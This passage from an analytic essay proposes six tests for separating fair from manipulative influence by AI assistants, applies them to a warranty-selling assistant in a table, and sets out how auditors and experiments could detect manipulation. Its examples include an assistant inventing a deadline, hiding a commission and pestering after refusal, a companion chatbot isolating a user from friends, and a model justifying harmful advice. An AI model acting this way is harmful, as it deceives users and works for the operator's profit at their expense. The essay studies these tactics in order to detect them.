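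A disclosure test can also rule out harmless influence. Suppose a man who is terrified of flying opens a chatbot during take-off, and it keeps asking him about his garden. If it explained that the questions were meant to distract him, they might stop working. Yet few people would object to them, and he probably wouldn't either.

One test is whether the person would endorse the influence on reflection. The questions about the garden pass, and most pestering fails, since a buyer who spent 120 euros just to end it will usually regret the purchase. But an influence can also shape the judgement people later use to assess it. A companion chatbot might spend a year persuading a man that his friends don't understand him. If he stops seeing them and sincerely says he is better off, his endorsement is partly a product of that persuasion.

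It helps to ask users about the method as well as the result, and to ask early. Before his first conversation, the man could have said whether he wanted a companion that discouraged him from seeing his friends. OpenAI forbids AI relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human ones, even if the user wants one, and operators can't override this rule.

### Changing the facts and the interests

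*Would the system say the same if the facts, or its principal's interests, were different?* A principal is whoever the system acts for, such as a shop. Good advice should change if the facts change, but stay the same if only the shop's profit changes.

The warranty breaks even for the buyer at a failure rate of 40%. An honest assistant should therefore recommend it to few buyers when 5% of laptops fail and to most buyers when 60% do. Its recommendations should not depend on whether the shop earns 30 euros on each warranty or nothing. If an assistant recommends the warranty equally often at both failure rates, but stops when the shop earns nothing from it, its advice serves the shop rather than the buyer.

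This question works badly when someone has asked for one side of an argument. A model that writes a speech for a candidate will praise the candidate whatever the facts are, and would write an equally good speech for the opponent if the user preferred that. This is fine as long as the reader knows what the speech is. The question also misses honest mistakes. If a supplier gives the shop a false failure rate, the assistant may repeat it without regard to profit and mislead every buyer.

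### Reasons, refusal and the person's condition

One test is whether the influence helps the person weigh reasons. It distinguishes quoting a laptop warranty at 33 cents a day from quoting the full price of 120 euros, although both are accurate. A shop can measure the difference by asking buyers afterwards how often laptops fail and what the warranty covers. If most buyers can answer after reading one wording and hardly any can after reading another, the first wording has helped them more.

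But a lot of good conversation, such as greetings and jokes, doesn't help anyone weigh reasons, so it would fail the test. The test would also pass every sound argument that Gorin's man with the journal gave, although he gave them only to earn trust for a lie.

*Can they refuse and leave without penalty?* Turning down a good offer always means giving something up, so this test should count only penalties that the system itself adds. It works well for companion chatbots that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. It is useless against lies. The smoker could have closed the window at any time, but he would still have believed that he had a one-in-two chance of dying.

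*Do the methods suit this person's condition?* In an example from OpenAI, a user writes that he feels incredible after two nights without sleep, is getting closer to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. OpenAI wants the model to notice the signs of mania and suggest rest and someone to talk to, although a list of flights would be the right answer for most people. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) also introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

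The same caution can insult people. A student who writes with the same enthusiasm after staying up for two nights to finish a thesis may just want a cheap flight. Sending her to a therapist would misjudge her condition and treat her as less capable than she is. The less information a model has about someone, the more sense it makes to check with them before changing its approach.

### The warranty case, tested

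The table applies the six questions to the assistant's seven ways of advising a laptop buyer. Its answers are for a buyer who could afford a repair, except where she has admitted to worrying about money. "Depends" means the example doesn't give enough detail to answer the question.

| What the assistant does | Survives disclosure | Endorsed on reflection | Follows facts, not profit | Helps weigh reasons | Free to refuse | Fits her condition |
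|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the figures | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Adds a vivid, fair picture | Pass | Depends | Depends | Depends | Pass | Depends |
| Hides the commission | Depends | Fail | Depends | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Omits the 5% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Makes the offer when she mentions money worries | Depends | Depends | Depends | Fail | Pass | Fail |
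| Invents a midnight deadline | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Keeps asking after a refusal | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |

A shop that tested only whether people were free to refuse would approve six of the seven, including the lie. If it tested only for disclosure, it would approve the pestering.

The results for the vivid picture depend on the buyer and the shop's motive. An anxious buyer may think of nothing but the dead screen, while one who has never considered a breakdown may understand the 5% better. The result for the offer after her confession depends on why the assistant makes it. The assistant could admit to making the offer because she might struggle to find 300 euros, but not because worried people buy more.

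The six questions give identical results for omitting the 5% and inventing a deadline, although most people would think the lie about the deadline worse. The questions mostly concern how an influence affects the buyer's decision, which both tactics may damage equally. They don't measure how badly the shop has broken her trust. A rule against false statements is still worth having, and it is much easier to apply than any of the six questions.

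It would be better to have a person review a message that fails a single question than to block it automatically. Suppose each of the six questions wrongly fails 5% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent. About 74% of harmless messages (0.95 to the sixth power) would pass all six, so if the shop blocked every message that failed a question, it would block roughly one in four harmless ones.

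### Who can apply which test?

A model can apply some of these questions during a conversation. The easiest is whether the buyer has already refused, because her refusal is in the text. The model can also check whether it has given her the price, the repair cost and the failure rate, and it can account for anything she has said about her condition. It can roughly apply the disclosure question by considering whether it could tell her its real reason for raising the warranty now.

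These self-checks have limits. The operator may not have told the model about the commission, or may have told it to keep its instructions confidential. A badly trained model may also judge itself poorly. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, a model justified its harmful advice as good for users.

An auditor with logs of many conversations can find patterns that aren't visible in any one of them. Suppose an AI sales assistant offers a warranty in 25% of ordinary conversations but in 70% of those where the customer has just mentioned money trouble. Any one offer could be a coincidence, but chance would not explain a gap that large across a thousand conversations of each kind. The auditor can also count how many messages pass between a customer's first "no" and the end of the sales pitch.

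An auditor can't tell from logs alone what the assistant would have said if the facts or the shop's profit had been different. To find out, the auditor needs access to the assistant and its instructions in order to rerun the same conversations with the commission set to zero or the failure rate set to 60%. This requires no human participants, but the shop must reveal what it earns, and names must be removed from the logs because they may include details of customers' debts and illnesses.

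Disclosure, reflection and understanding concern what happens in people's minds, so measuring them properly takes a randomised experiment like Google DeepMind's manipulation studies.

As a simpler test, a shop could show half its buyers a line disclosing the commission. If 30% buy the warranty without the line and 20% buy it with the line, about a third of the sales made without it depended on buyers not knowing about the commission. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the shop would need roughly 290 buyers in each group, which a medium-sized shop could reach in weeks.

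To measure reflection, the shop could write to all warranty buyers a week after their purchase, set out all the figures and offer a one-click refund. Some people who regret the purchase won't bother to click, so the refund rate will understate regret. Comparing the rates between groups is more informative. If 10% of the buyers who saw every figure at the start ask for their money back, and 40% of those who were told about a midnight deadline do, the shop has learned that the deadline led more people to buy warranties they later regretted.
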